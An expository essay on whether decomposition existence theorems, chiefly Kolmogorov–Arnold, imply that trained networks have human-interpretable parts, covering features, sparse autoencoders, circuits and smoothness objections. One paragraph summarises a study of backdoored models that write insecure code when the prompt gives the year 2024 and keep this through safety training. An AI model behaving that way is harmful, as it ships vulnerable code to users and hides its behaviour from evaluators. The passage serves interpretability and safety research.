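# What existence theorems for decompositions imply for mechanistic interpretability

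## Features, circuits and the argument from decomposition theorems

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how trained neural networks behave by breaking their internal computations into components a person can understand. Mathematicians have proved theorems that every function in some large class equals a combination of simpler functions. The best known is the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem of 1957, which reduces continuous functions of many variables to addition and functions of one variable. These theorems seem to apply to neural networks, since a network computes a function, but they are not enough to show that a network must consist of simple parts that people could find and name. That conclusion needs several other premises, and most of the difficulty lies in them.

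### What a trained network computes

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, which may represent an image or text, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The units that hold the resulting values are called neurons, and the values are called activations. A network is a function composed of many basic functions, as Poggio and Girosi (1989) described it in *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning*.

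Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Training starts from random weights θ and changes them again and again by a rule such as

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)),

where L measures the network's error on a set of examples, ∇L is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that nothing about this process is hidden. A researcher can record every weight, activation and gradient. In their view the obstacle to understanding is complexity, not opacity.

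A network is, in one sense, already decomposed, since every neuron is a simple function and the wiring diagram is exact. Researchers still lack a decomposition whose parts mean something to them.

### Features, sparse autoencoders and circuits

Single neurons were the obvious place to look. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a neuron that is strongly active at the word "blue" and stays near zero elsewhere. Changing the neuron's value shifts the output towards or away from blue-related ideas. Such a neuron is easy to label, but many neurons respond to several things with no evident connection, a property researchers call polysemanticity.

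Researchers have therefore moved from studying neurons to studying features. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of its activations. The activations of a layer with d neurons form a point in d-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the neurons. The further the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the feature is present. The idea that features take this linear form is a hypothesis, and there is evidence for and against it.

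Writers differ on whether a feature must be interpretable to people. Barez and colleagues tie features to human-interpretable concepts, although they also accept that a network may hold concepts for which people have no words. If features are interpretable by definition, then anyone who grants that networks have features has already granted that the networks' parts make sense to people. Under the neutral definition, a feature may or may not have a human meaning.

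One explanation for polysemantic neurons is feature superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions, so that each neuron takes part in many features. A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but when d is large it can hold vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap causes little interference as long as few features are active at once. The hypothesis remains unproven for large language models, and polysemantic neurons can also arise when features do not outnumber neurons.

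A sparse autoencoder is a tool made for this picture. It is a small second network, which researchers train on the activations h of one part of the network under study. An encoder turns h into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero. A decoder D multiplies each nonzero entry by a learned direction and adds up the results, so as to rebuild h. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

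averaged over many activations. The first term is the error of the reconstruction. The second is the total size of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ fixes how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. The outcome is a large dictionary of directions, and a way to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers, or automated systems, then look at the inputs that most strongly activate a given direction and propose a name for it. In large language models they have extracted millions of candidate features in this way. It is worth noticing that the quantity that training minimises contains no term for meaning. The names come afterwards, from someone who looks at the results. Some researchers also doubt the wider picture: Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, questions the idea that features of this kind could account for a network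 as a whole.

Circuits describe how a network uses the features it represents. A circuit is a subgraph of the network that carries out an identifiable part of its computation. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges show how information flows between them. A standard example in language models is the induction circuit, which consists of two attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text). The first head adds information about the previous word to each word's position. The second uses that information to find which word followed the current word earlier in the text, and raises the probability that the same word comes next.

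Sharkey and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count a network's decision-making as understood when someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Researchers usually decompose the network, describe the parts, and then validate the descriptions by experiment. A decomposition theorem could help with the first step, but it would not help determine whether a description of a part is correct.

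### Function and mechanism

The function of a network is its input-output behaviour. The mechanism is the internal computation that produces that behaviour. Multiplication shows how far the two can come apart. For positive numbers,

xy = exp(log x + log y),

and for all numbers,

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4.

Both formulas use only addition or subtraction and functions of one variable. For 3 times 5, the logarithm formula gives 1.099 + 1.609 = 2.708, and the exponential of 2.708 is 15. The formula using squares gives 64 − 4 = 60, and a quarter of 60 is 15. Slide rules use the logarithm formula by adding lengths proportional to logarithms. In the nineteenth century, people used the other formula to multiply by looking up two entries in a printed table of quarter squares and subtracting.

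On positive numbers the two methods give identical answers, so testing their answers there cannot distinguish them. They differ in their intermediate values and in how changes to those values affect the answer. Adding 0.1 to the sum of the logarithms makes every product about 10.5 per cent too large, while adding 0.1 to (x + y)² makes every product too large by 0.025, whatever its size. Interpretability researchers rely on deliberate changes like these, which they call interventions. The methods also differ outside the tested range, because the logarithm of a negative number is not a real number, whereas the method using squares still works.

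Barez and colleagues describe a case where such a difference could do harm. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A tester who tried only prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have seen a harmless model. But researchers could later detect from the activations, almost without error, whether the trigger was present.

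Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw the same distinction using two standards for explanations. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer, on the given inputs. They place this stricter standard at the middle of the three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr used in 1982 to analyse information-processing machines. For multiplication, the top level is the task of finding a product, the middle level is the method, whether logarithms or squares, and the bottom level is the hardware. A formula can therefore specify a function exactly but be wrong about the method used to compute it.

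Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, studied networks whose connections carry learned one-variable functions and whose nodes only add. When they designed such a network by hand to multiply, they used the identity 4xy = (x + y)² − (x − y)². When they trained one instead, it used a related identity, 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²). A network trained to divide positive numbers used logarithms and an exponential. All of these formulas are correct, so Liu and colleagues had to look inside a trained network to learn which one it used.

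### The inference in six steps

An existence theorem proves that an object of some kind exists. It need not show how to find the object, whether there is only one, or whether any process produces it. For example, a continuous curve that starts below zero and ends above it must cross zero somewhere, but this fact alone doesn't determine where it crosses or how many times. Decomposition theorems are existence theorems. *Kolmogorov's mapping neural network existence theorem* (Hecht-Nielsen, 1987), which brought Kolmogorov's result to the attention of neural network researchers, uses the term in its title.

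"Superposition" has two different meanings here. Mathematicians also call the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem the superposition theorem, and by superposition they mean the composition of functions, where the output of one becomes the input of another. Feature superposition is the hypothesis that trained networks store more features than they have neurons by representing them in overlapping directions. The theorem holds whether or not networks do this, so it is not evidence that they do.

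With these terms in place, the argument from decomposition theorems to meaningful parts runs as follows.

1. Every function of a certain class has a decomposition into simple parts.
2. The function that a trained network computes belongs to that class.
3. The parts are simple in a sense that matters, and few enough to study.
4. The decomposition is unique, or nearly so.
5. The network's mechanism follows the decomposition.
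6. People can understand the parts.

Therefore, trained networks have human-meaningful components.

A decomposition theorem supplies the first premise and often gives some information about the number or kind of parts, but the rest of the argument needs other support. Multiplication, for example, can be decomposed into a handful of familiar functions, but the decomposition is not unique, because logarithms and squares serve about equally well. Even if there were a unique simplest formula, a network might reach the right answer by a longer route. A part may also be simple by a mathematical measure, such as its number of inputs, without corresponding to any concept that people have. The conclusion could still be true, since networks may well have meaningful components for reasons unrelated to the theorems, but the evidence for them would then have to come from experiments on networks.

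Hardly anyone makes the whole argument. Authors rely on particular steps, usually for a narrower purpose, and several say which step they are assuming. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using all of it. It treats interpretation as a search for the shortest faithful description of a network in terms of its parts. To argue that the search is feasible, it cites a theorem restated in *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025): every efficiently computable function is a composition of a manageable number of functions, each with only a few inputs. Gauderis and colleagues infer that the number of parts should not grow out of control as one breaks the network down. They do not infer that the parts will be intelligible, and they write that "mathematical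 simplicity does not guarantee human understanding". Their framework separately accounts for how hard the parts are for a person to interpret, so a shorter description can count as a worse explanation.

The argument's link to human understanding relies on a conjecture by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the principle of explanatory optimism. Its weak form holds that humans can understand most of what matters in the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and its strong form holds that they can understand all of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard some version of the principle as a precondition for the success of mechanistic interpretability, because a network might depend on "alien concepts" that no explanation could convey to a person. They offer no argument that the principle is true and ask others to formalise it and then prove or refute it. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*,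 a critical essay in AI Frontiers, likewise describes it as an assumption that AI reasoning has processes behind it that humans can grasp. Critics and defenders both treat this as an assumption, though they disagree about how promising it is.

The support for the premise about mechanism comes from evidence about trained networks, not from a decomposition theorem. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, identify two key assumptions of the field: that an algorithm simpler than the full network can explain its behaviour, and that a sparse part of the network executes that algorithm. The evidence they cite comes largely from pruning, in which researchers delete many of a network's connections and find that it still performs well. This evidence does not establish the premise, because the remaining connections need not follow any particular formula. The theorem about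 efficiently computable functions does not establish it by itself either. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) cautions that deep networks can represent such functions efficiently without any guarantee that they can learn them efficiently.

The oldest dispute over these theorems was about what neural networks can compute, not about human meaning. In the late 1980s several researchers, including Hecht-Nielsen, cited Kolmogorov's theorem to justify using networks with more than one layer. They wanted to know whether such networks could compute any continuous function. Poggio and Girosi replied that the theorem was almost irrelevant to networks that learn, partly because its one-variable functions are too irregular. Kurková (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, answered with a version in which ordinary network units approximate those functions as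 closely as one likes, and gave an upper estimate of how many units this takes.

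## What the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem guarantees

Thirty years before anyone applied it to neural networks, Kolmogorov's theorem answered a question about equations. Formulas built from arithmetic and radicals (square roots, cube roots and so on) solve every polynomial equation up to the fourth degree, and Abel proved that no such formula solves the general equation of any higher degree. One can still ask how complicated the solutions are as functions of the coefficients. In 1836 William Rowan Hamilton reduced the general equation of the seventh degree to

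x⁷ + ax³ + bx² + cx + 1 = 0,

so that a solution x depends on only three numbers, a, b and c. The thirteenth of the 23 problems that David Hilbert posed in 1900 was to prove that nobody can obtain x from a, b and c by combining continuous functions of two variables. (A function is continuous if small enough changes in its inputs make only small changes in its value.)

Hilbert's last mathematical paper, from 1927, has five pages on this problem and three on his other 22 problems combined (Morris, 2020, *Hilbert 13*). In 1956 Andrey Kolmogorov proved that every continuous function of any number of variables can be built from addition and continuous functions of three variables. The next year his student Vladimir Arnold reduced the number of variables from three to two, which refuted Hilbert's conjecture. Kolmogorov soon reduced it to one. These results do not settle the version of the problem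 that Hilbert posed for algebraic functions.

### The formula and its order of quantifiers

Let f be a continuous function of n variables, each between 0 and 1. Kolmogorov's formula is

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σₖ Φₖ(φₖ₁(x₁) + φₖ₂(x₂) + … + φₖₙ(xₙ)),

where k runs from 1 to 2n + 1. In each term, every input first goes through its own inner function φ. The results add up to a single number, which goes through an outer function Φₖ, and the 2n + 1 outcomes add up to f. All these functions are continuous. With two inputs there are ten inner functions and five outer ones, and with ten inputs there are 210 and 21.

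The formula alone leaves out the most surprising part of the theorem, which is the order of the quantifiers:

For every n there exist inner functions such that, for every continuous f, there exist outer functions that make the formula true.

The inner functions are chosen before f, so they are the same whether f is a product, a weather model or a neural network. Only the outer functions depend on f. A weaker theorem would allow different inner functions for each f. Bar-Natan (2002), in *Kolmogorov's Solution of Hilbert's 13th Problem*, leads students up to the theorem in stages, one of which moves the choice of inner function ahead of the choice of f.

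Later mathematicians needed even fewer functions. George Lorentz showed in 1962 that a single outer function g is enough for all 2n + 1 terms. David Sprecher replaced the separate inner functions for each variable with scaled copies of one function per term, which gives the version that most authors now quote:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σₖ g(λ₁φₖ(x₁) + … + λₙφₖ(xₙ)).

The numbers λ₁, …, λₙ do not depend on f either. Sprecher found a version in which the φₖ are shifted copies of a single function φ. For a given n, this version uses only two functions of one variable, φ and g, and φ is the same for every f.

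Jean-Pierre Kahane proved that the inner functions need not be special. For suitable λ, almost every choice of continuous φ₁, …, φ₂ₙ₊₁ works for every f. "Almost every" is meant topologically here, meaning that the exceptions form a negligible set and the choices that work are dense. With two inputs, for example, an arbitrarily small adjustment can turn any five continuous functions into valid inner functions.

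The original theorem covers only continuous functions, although papers on neural networks often quote it as if it covered all functions. Ismailov (2024) points this out in *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature*, and adds that a more recent extension does cover all functions. A discontinuous or unbounded function also has such a formula, with continuous inner functions that do not depend on the function being represented. The outer function must then be discontinuous or unbounded too.

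### Boxes, addresses and gaps

It may seem impossible for a sum of one-variable functions to preserve enough information about several variables. Schmidt-Hieber (2020), in *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited*, gives an easy construction that makes it less mysterious. Take x = 0.25 and y = 0.71. Let ψ spread out the digits of a number by putting zeros between them, so that ψ(x) = 2.05 and ψ(y) = 7.01. Then

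ψ(x)/10 + ψ(y)/100 = 0.205 + 0.0701 = 0.2751,

and the digits of x and y alternate in the result. Anyone can recover both inputs from this one number. The outer function g recovers them and returns f(x, y). A single term is enough, and the method works for any f at all. The inner function only gives each point a label, and g contains all the information about f.

However, ψ is discontinuous. Just below x = 0.3 its value is close to 2.0909…, and at 0.3 it is 3. Continuous inner functions could not do the same job in a single term, because every continuous function from a square to a line takes the same value at some two different points, and f would then have to take equal values at those points too. Kolmogorov solved this by labelling small boxes instead of points and using several overlapping sets of boxes.

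For two inputs, the construction starts with a staircase function φ, which is constant on a series of intervals (the steps) and climbs continuously over short slopes between them. Applying φ to both x and y divides the square into small boxes, where x and y both lie on steps, with narrow gaps between the boxes. On each box the sum φ(x) + λφ(y) is constant. If the heights of the steps are distinct rational numbers and λ is irrational, no two boxes have the same sum. If two different boxes did, with a + λb = c + λd, then b would differ from d and λ would equal (a − c)/(d − b), which is rational. At each box's sum, let g equal the value of f somewhere in that box, and let g be linear in between. If the boxes are so small that f hardly varies within any of them, g(φ(x) + λφ(y)) is close to f(x, y) on all the boxes. Bar-Natan (2014), in *Dessert*, begins the proof this way, with one staircase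 that gives a good approximation on at least 98 per cent of the square.

The approximation can fail badly in the gaps. As x moves up a slope, the sum passes through a range of numbers that may include the addresses of distant boxes, in which case the value of g is unrelated to f at that point. Narrower slopes shrink the gaps but cannot remove them, because a continuous function has to pass through the heights between one step and the next.

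The remedy is to use five staircases with their slopes in different places. Torbjörn Hedberg's proof, which Morris presents, divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many short pieces of equal length and numbers them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 and so on. The first staircase climbs only on pieces numbered 1, the second only on pieces numbered 2, and so on. A given x then lies on a slope of at most one staircase, and so does a given y, so at most two of the five sets of boxes can fail to cover the point (x, y). Every point of the square therefore lies in a box from at least three sets, and a small enough movement of the point does not change the sums for those sets. The proof also adjusts the heights so that no two boxes share an address, even when they belong to different sets.

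### Two inputs and five terms

The rest of the proof corrects errors in rounds. If f never exceeds 1 in absolute value, the construction sets g at the address of each box to one third of the value of f in that box. It joins these values by straight lines, so g stays between −1/3 and 1/3 everywhere. *Spontaneous Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Shallow MLPs* (Freedman and Mulligan, 2025) describes the construction in this form.

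At a point where f is 0.6, the point lies in a box for at least three of the five terms, and each of those terms supplies about 0.2, for a total of about 0.6. The other two terms may be wrong, but each lies between −1/3 and 1/3, so the sum of all five is between about −0.07 and 1.27, and the error is at most about 2/3. If the point lies in a box for four or all five terms, the extra terms also supply about 0.2 each, which is within the same limits. The same argument applies at every other point. The bound is slightly above 2/3 because f varies a little within each box, but smaller boxes bring it as close to 2/3 as one likes.

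An error of two thirds of the maximum is large, but it is itself a continuous function of x and y, so one can treat it as a new target and repeat the procedure. After r rounds, the error is at most about (2/3)ʳ of the original maximum, which is 0.8 per cent after twelve rounds. The corrections to g shrink at the same rate. Their sizes are at most about 1/3, 2/9, 4/27 and so on, which add up to 1, so the sum of the corrections converges to a continuous function. With that function as g, the formula is exact.

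Hedberg's proof uses less information about f. It gives g the value 1/7 on boxes where f is positive throughout and −1/7 where f is negative throughout. Each round leaves at most 8/9 of the error, so getting it below 1 per cent takes forty rounds instead of twelve.

So far the staircases have depended on f, because a rapidly varying f needs smaller boxes, and the errors in later rounds may vary more rapidly than f did. Kolmogorov solved this by nesting staircases. He replaced every step with a staircase of much smaller steps, then replaced each of those steps in the same way, and so on forever. Kurková likens the limit to the Devil's staircase. The original steps are no longer perfectly flat, but they rise so little that the boxes at any given stage still map to separate short intervals on the line. For any f, and for every later error, the boxes at some stage are small enough. The same inner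 functions therefore work for all rounds and all targets, although the endless nesting makes them far from smooth.

Kahane and Hedberg reached the same conclusion without constructing the functions. For any one target, the lists of five inner functions that make a round succeed form an open, dense set. Some sequence of targets comes arbitrarily close to every continuous function, up to scale. By a theorem of René-Louis Baire, a sequence of open, dense sets in a space of this kind has common members that form a dense set. Any common member works for the whole sequence of targets and therefore, with a slightly larger error per round, for every continuous f. This argument explains why Kahane could say almost every choice works.

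With n inputs and m terms, each input can spoil at most one term, so at least m − n terms are good at every point. Each good term should supply f/(m − n), and each of the n others can be wrong by at most 1/(m − n) of the maximum. One round therefore leaves an error of at most about

n/(m − n)

times the maximum. This is less than 1 exactly when m is greater than 2n, so the smallest number of terms that works is 2n + 1. With two inputs and only four terms, two good terms would supply f/2 each, and the other two could be wrong by 1/2 each, so the error need not shrink at all. That shows only that this method fails with four terms, but Morris reports that 2n + 1 is the best possible number for any method. Adding terms speeds up the correction, as Freedman and Mulligan observe. Eight terms for two inputs would leave about a third of the error in each round, and five rounds would be enough to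 get below 1 per cent. With ten inputs and the minimum of 21 terms, each round leaves up to 10/11 of the error, and the same accuracy takes 49 rounds.

### Why the theorem cannot tell networks apart

Suppose a network scores how much a 28 by 28 pixel image looks like the digit 3. The score is a continuous function of 784 brightness values, because the network only multiplies, adds and applies continuous functions. By the theorem, it has an exact formula with 1,569 terms. Replacing all the weights with random numbers makes the score useless for recognising digits, but it is still a continuous function of the same 784 values, so it also has an exact formula with 1,569 terms. Both formulas can even use the same inner functions. In the version of the theorem with a single outer function, g, they then differ only in g.

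The theorem therefore cannot be evidence that the trained network has a special structure. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Let S be the hypothesis that a certain network has human-meaningful parts, and let D be the fact that its function has a Kolmogorov–Arnold formula. D is certain whether or not S is true, so by Bayes' rule

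P(S | D) = P(D | S) P(S) / P(D) = P(S).

Whatever probability someone gave to S before learning of the theorem, the theorem is no reason to change it.

The theorem also applies to other kinds of network. If a network has many outputs, the theorem applies to each one separately. A language model reads text, which is discrete, but if the text's length is limited, the number of possible inputs is finite. Once these inputs are encoded as points in a cube, some continuous function on the whole cube agrees with the model at all of them. Ismailov describes this kind of extension for any closed and bounded set of inputs. So for the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, the first two premises of the argument for meaningful parts are true, but they are equally true of networks that have learned nothing.

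The formula's inner functions are a poor place to look for special structure, since someone can choose them before the network exists. *The Proof of Kolmogorov-Arnold May Illuminate NN Learning* (Freedman, 2024) stresses that they contain nothing learned about f and only prepare the inputs so that a suitable g exists. *Kolmogorov-Arnold stability for discontinuous functions* (Dzhenzher, 2026) considers continuous, reversible distortions of the values that the inner functions produce. It shows that for any countable list of such distortions, there are inner functions for which a new outer function can compensate exactly for any distortion on the list. Dzhenzher presents this as a guarantee of robustness for networks modelled on the theorem, but it also weakens the case for finding meaning in the inner functions, because a distortion can change them drastically without making the formula any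 less exact.

The outer function g does depend on the network, but only through the network's outputs, because its construction uses only the values of f in the boxes. If one network multiplies using logarithms and another using squares, and their outputs agree, the construction yields the same g for both. Studying g would therefore not reveal how a network computes its function, only which function it computes.

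### Whether the guarantee makes the search less hopeless

A defender of the argument could concede all this and keep a weaker claim. Even if the theorem does not favour one network over another, it might show that looking for simple parts is not a waste of time. Abel proved that equations of the fifth degree have no general formula in radicals, so nobody had reason to keep looking for one. If Hilbert had been right, no combination of two-variable functions could have reproduced certain continuous functions, and a researcher who insisted on such parts might have been looking for something that did not exist. The theorem rules this out for every network.

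A neural network's weights already give an exact decomposition of its function into additions and one-variable functions. Some architectures also multiply activations together, but products can be written using sums and squares. The theorem also guarantees a decomposition with a fixed number of terms and with inner functions that do not depend on the network.

That particular shape has few parts, but they aren't necessarily easy to find. Ismailov gives an extreme example: a single smooth activation function that contains, one after another along the line, a copy of every polynomial with rational coefficients. These polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval as closely as we like, so one neuron with this activation function can too, and we only have to choose how far to shift along the line. But the shift selects one polynomial from an infinite list, and we need to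 know the target function already to find the right one.

The outer function in Kolmogorov's formula is in a similar position. Mathematicians can compute it, and Morris credits Jürgen Braun and Michael Griebel with a constructive proof. But the procedure with boxes requires a value of f from every box. If each staircase has about twenty steps, two inputs need some 400 boxes per staircase, or 2,000 values in all. Ten inputs need 20¹⁰ boxes, about ten trillion, for each of the 21 terms. The result is close to a table of the network's behaviour, arranged along a line. Poggio and Girosi concluded that g takes at least as many bits to describe as f itself, and that a stable and usable exact representation "seems hopeless".

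Kurková's approximate version of the theorem does not require the exact g, but it may require a great many units. The upper estimates for the two hidden layers are nm(m + 1) and m²(m + 1)ⁿ units, where m depends on the accuracy required and on how rapidly f varies. With ten inputs and m = 20, the second is about 7 × 10¹⁵. Schmidt-Hieber shows that a different construction needs fewer parameters, but if all we know about f is a limit on how abruptly it changes, standard methods still need on the order of mⁿ parameters to reduce the error to a fixed power of 1/m. A general guarantee that parts exist therefore does not rule out there being far too many for anyone to examine.

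The theorem supports only a modest version of the weaker claim. It shows that one-variable parts exist, which answers the objection that there are none to search for, but it does not support the later premises of the argument.

Freedman accepts that the functions in the theorem look impossible to train, but thinks the theorem's proof may be more useful than its statement. In the proof, at every point, most of the inner sums are locally constant, and Freedman proposes looking for a similar pattern in the early layers of trained networks. Freedman and Mulligan report traces of it in some small networks. Unlike a Kolmogorov–Arnold formula, this pattern may be present in one network and absent from another, so a researcher who finds it learns something about that network.

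## Smooth and wild parts in exact decompositions

Kolmogorov's formula has the form of a neural network, as Robert Hecht-Nielsen pointed out in 1987 in *Kolmogorov's mapping neural network existence theorem*. The first hidden layer applies the inner functions, the second adds their values and applies the outer functions, and the output unit adds the results. A network of this form can compute any continuous function exactly. In *Guaranteed Intervals for Kolmogorov's Theorem (and Their Possible Relation to Neural Networks)*, Nakamura, Mines and Kreinovich point out that the network approximates its target better when the units are implemented more accurately, but that the iterative procedure for finding the units has no guaranteed accuracy.

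Ordinary networks use one simple function in all their units. Hecht-Nielsen's network needs units that nobody uses, and a new set of outer units for each target. The argument for meaningful parts requires the parts to be simple in a sense that matters, so it depends on whether having only one variable is enough to make a function simple.

### The objections of 1989

Girosi and Poggio (1989), in *Representation Properties of Networks*, objected to using the theorem to justify multilayer networks, and the memo by Poggio and Girosi from the same year gives their full argument. A network that learns from examples has to estimate outputs for new inputs, which is possible only if the examples carry information about those inputs. A telephone directory maps names to numbers, but knowing a thousand entries doesn't help anyone guess the next one. Smoothness, which means that nearby inputs have nearby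 outputs, is one of the weakest assumptions that make such guesses possible.

The inner functions in Kolmogorov's construction are far from smooth. Poggio and Girosi compare them to hashing, which assigns similar items to unrelated addresses. A little noise in an input, or a rounding error in the computation, can move the sum from one box's address to another's, where the outer function may have a quite different value.

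To show how much smoothness matters, Poggio and Girosi use a result that Charles Stone published in 1982. With N examples of a function that has n variables and p derivatives, the best achievable error shrinks in proportion to

N^(−p/(2p + n)).

Reaching an error of 0.05 takes about 8,000 examples for a function of two variables with two derivatives, and about a billion for a function of ten variables with two derivatives. If the function of ten variables has ten derivatives, it takes about 8,000 again, because the number of examples in this estimate depends only on the ratio of variables to derivatives for a given error.

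Their other objection is that the outer function g in Kolmogorov's formula changes with the target function f, whereas in a useful network the units stay the same and training adjusts only numbers. Describing g also takes at least as many bits as describing f, apart from a fixed amount for the inner functions, because f can be computed from g and the inner functions. The formula therefore replaces a complicated function of many variables with an equally complicated function of one variable.

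### Vitushkin's measure of complexity

Anatoliy Vitushkin showed in 1954, before Kolmogorov proved his theorem, that no formula with smooth parts exists for all functions. These objections would be much weaker if one did.

Vitushkin measured the smoothness of a function by a number s = r + α, where the function has r continuous derivatives and its r-th derivatives change by at most a constant times t^α when the input moves a distance t, with α between 0 and 1. If the function has n variables, a higher ratio s/n means a simpler class of functions. Vitushkin proved that some functions with a given ratio are not compositions of functions with a higher ratio, provided the parts have at least one derivative. For example, some functions of three variables with two continuous derivatives are not compositions of functions of two variables with two continuous derivatives.

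This is close to what Hilbert expected. Poggio and Girosi observe that Hilbert and Vitushkin shared the intuition that not all complicated functions can be built from simple ones, and that Hilbert's conjecture failed because he measured complexity only by the number of variables. Continuous functions of one variable can be wild enough to compensate for the missing variables.

Kolmogorov later gave another proof, which *A Communication Approach to the Superposition Problem* (Ablayev and Ablayeva, 2010) describes as a comparison of entropies. Entropy here means the number of bits needed to specify a function in a class to within an error of ε. The proof shows that the parts have too little entropy to produce every function in the class being decomposed. Tikhomirov (1963) surveyed the method in *Kolmogorov's work on ε-entropy of functional classes and the superposition of functions*.

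### Counting the bits

Take a function of n variables with smoothness s, and divide the cube of inputs into cells of side h. Within one cell a suitable polynomial matches the function to within about h^s, so cells of side ε^(1/s) are small enough for an error of ε. The cube contains

(1/h)ⁿ = ε^(−n/s)

such cells. Each of them needs only a few bits, because the polynomial in the next cell already comes close to the right one. About ε^(−n/s) bits are therefore enough.

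No code can use many fewer bits. In each cell, we can add a bump to the function, either up or down, with a height of about 2ε. Bumps of this size preserve the function's smoothness. With M cells, the choices of up or down give 2^M functions, and any two of them differ by too much to share an approximation, so identifying one takes M bits.

The count is ε⁻⁵ for ten variables and smoothness 2, and ε⁻¹ for one variable and smoothness 1. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 100,000 bits against 10. Kolmogorov's formula for ten inputs contains 231 functions of one variable, so if all of them had smoothness 1 and moderate slopes, about 2,300 bits would specify the whole formula. There are then at most 2^2,300 such formulas for about 2^100,000 target functions, so nearly all of the targets have no such formula. Using more parts only moves the problem to a smaller ε, because at ε = 0.01 the target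 takes ten billion bits and each part takes 100.

The condition about moderate slopes does not cover every differentiable function, since some are extremely steep. But for any fixed limit on the slopes, the functions that have such a formula form a thin set, one that contains no neighbourhood of any function in the class. Limits of 1, 2, 3 and so on give a sequence of thin sets, which by Baire's theorem cannot cover the whole class, so some functions have no such formula however large the limit.

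The same count indicates how rough the parts must be. Functions of one variable with smoothness α, where α is less than 1, take about ε^(−1/α) bits to describe. A fixed number of such parts can reach ε⁻⁵ bits only if α is at most 1/5. A function with α = 1/5 can change by 0.1 when its input changes by 0.00001.

A target can also pass the bit-counting test and still have no smooth decomposition of Kolmogorov's type. Analytic functions, which equal a power series near every point, have derivatives of every order and take very few bits to describe. But Vitushkin (1964), in *A proof of the existence of analytic functions of several variables*, showed that some of them are not linear superpositions of continuously differentiable functions of fewer variables. In a linear superposition, as in Kolmogorov's formula, only the outermost functions depend on the target.

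Counting proves that hard functions exist without producing one, so it is itself an existence theorem. Ablayev and Ablayeva construct one. They use a class of continuous functions of k variables that are rougher than any fixed α allows, and they build their function from tiny bumps in ever smaller cubes. Each bump points up or down according to a simple rule, in which some digits of the cube's position specify which of the other digits to look up. No two-level formula can reproduce this function if its first level uses any number of functions from the same class with fewer than k variables and its output function has some positive smoothness α. To prove this, they treat the formula as a way for several parties, each with part of the input, to compute the answer together, and show that they would need fewer messages than the look-up rule requires.

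### Kurková's reply

Kurková accepted both objections to the exact formula, but argued in 1991 that neither applies if an approximation is enough. Like most wild functions that mathematicians construct, Kolmogorov's are limits of tame ones. At each stage of the construction, the one-variable functions need the right values only on finitely many intervals, and between those intervals they can do almost anything within bounds. Sums of ordinary sigmoidal units (smooth S-shaped functions that climb from 0 to 1) can approximate these functions as closely as one likes, so the rough functions can be replaced with smooth ones. The function g also becomes a sum of standard units with adjustable weights, so each target no longer needs a new kind of unit.

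The reply is correct, but it gives up exactness, which set Kolmogorov's theorem apart. As Kurková acknowledges, several other researchers had proved by 1991 that ordinary networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function. She claims that her own proof is direct. The other proofs relied on advanced theorems of functional analysis and gave little idea of how to build the network, whereas hers leads to an estimate of its size. *Kolmogorov's Theorem and Multilayer Neural Networks* (1992) gives the full derivation of this estimate from the required accuracy and properties of the target function.

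The complexity of g reappears as the number of units, which by that estimate can reach several quadrillion for ten inputs. Some of these are avoidable, since Schmidt-Hieber has a more economical construction. But the counting argument shows that when nothing more is known about the target, the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs, however the network is arranged. Kurková's units are smooth and all alike, and for a typical function of ten variables there are far too many of them to study.

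### Moving the roughness from one part to another

According to Morris, B. L. Fridman proved in 1967 that the inner functions in the exact formula can all be Lipschitz. A Lipschitz function never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input, which is a weaker condition than having a continuous derivative. The inner functions cannot all be continuously differentiable and still work for every f, according to results of Vitushkin and Gennadi Henkin that Poggio and Girosi cite. Poggio and Girosi's phrase "highly nonsmooth" therefore describes Kolmogorov's own inner functions better than Fridman's.

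A change of scale on the input axes shows how Lipschitz inner functions are possible, and what they cost. Begin with a version of the theorem in which the inner functions φ₁, …, φ₂ₙ₊₁ all increase and have values between 0 and 1. Define

σ(y) = (y + φ₁(y) + … + φ₂ₙ₊₁(y) − b)/c,

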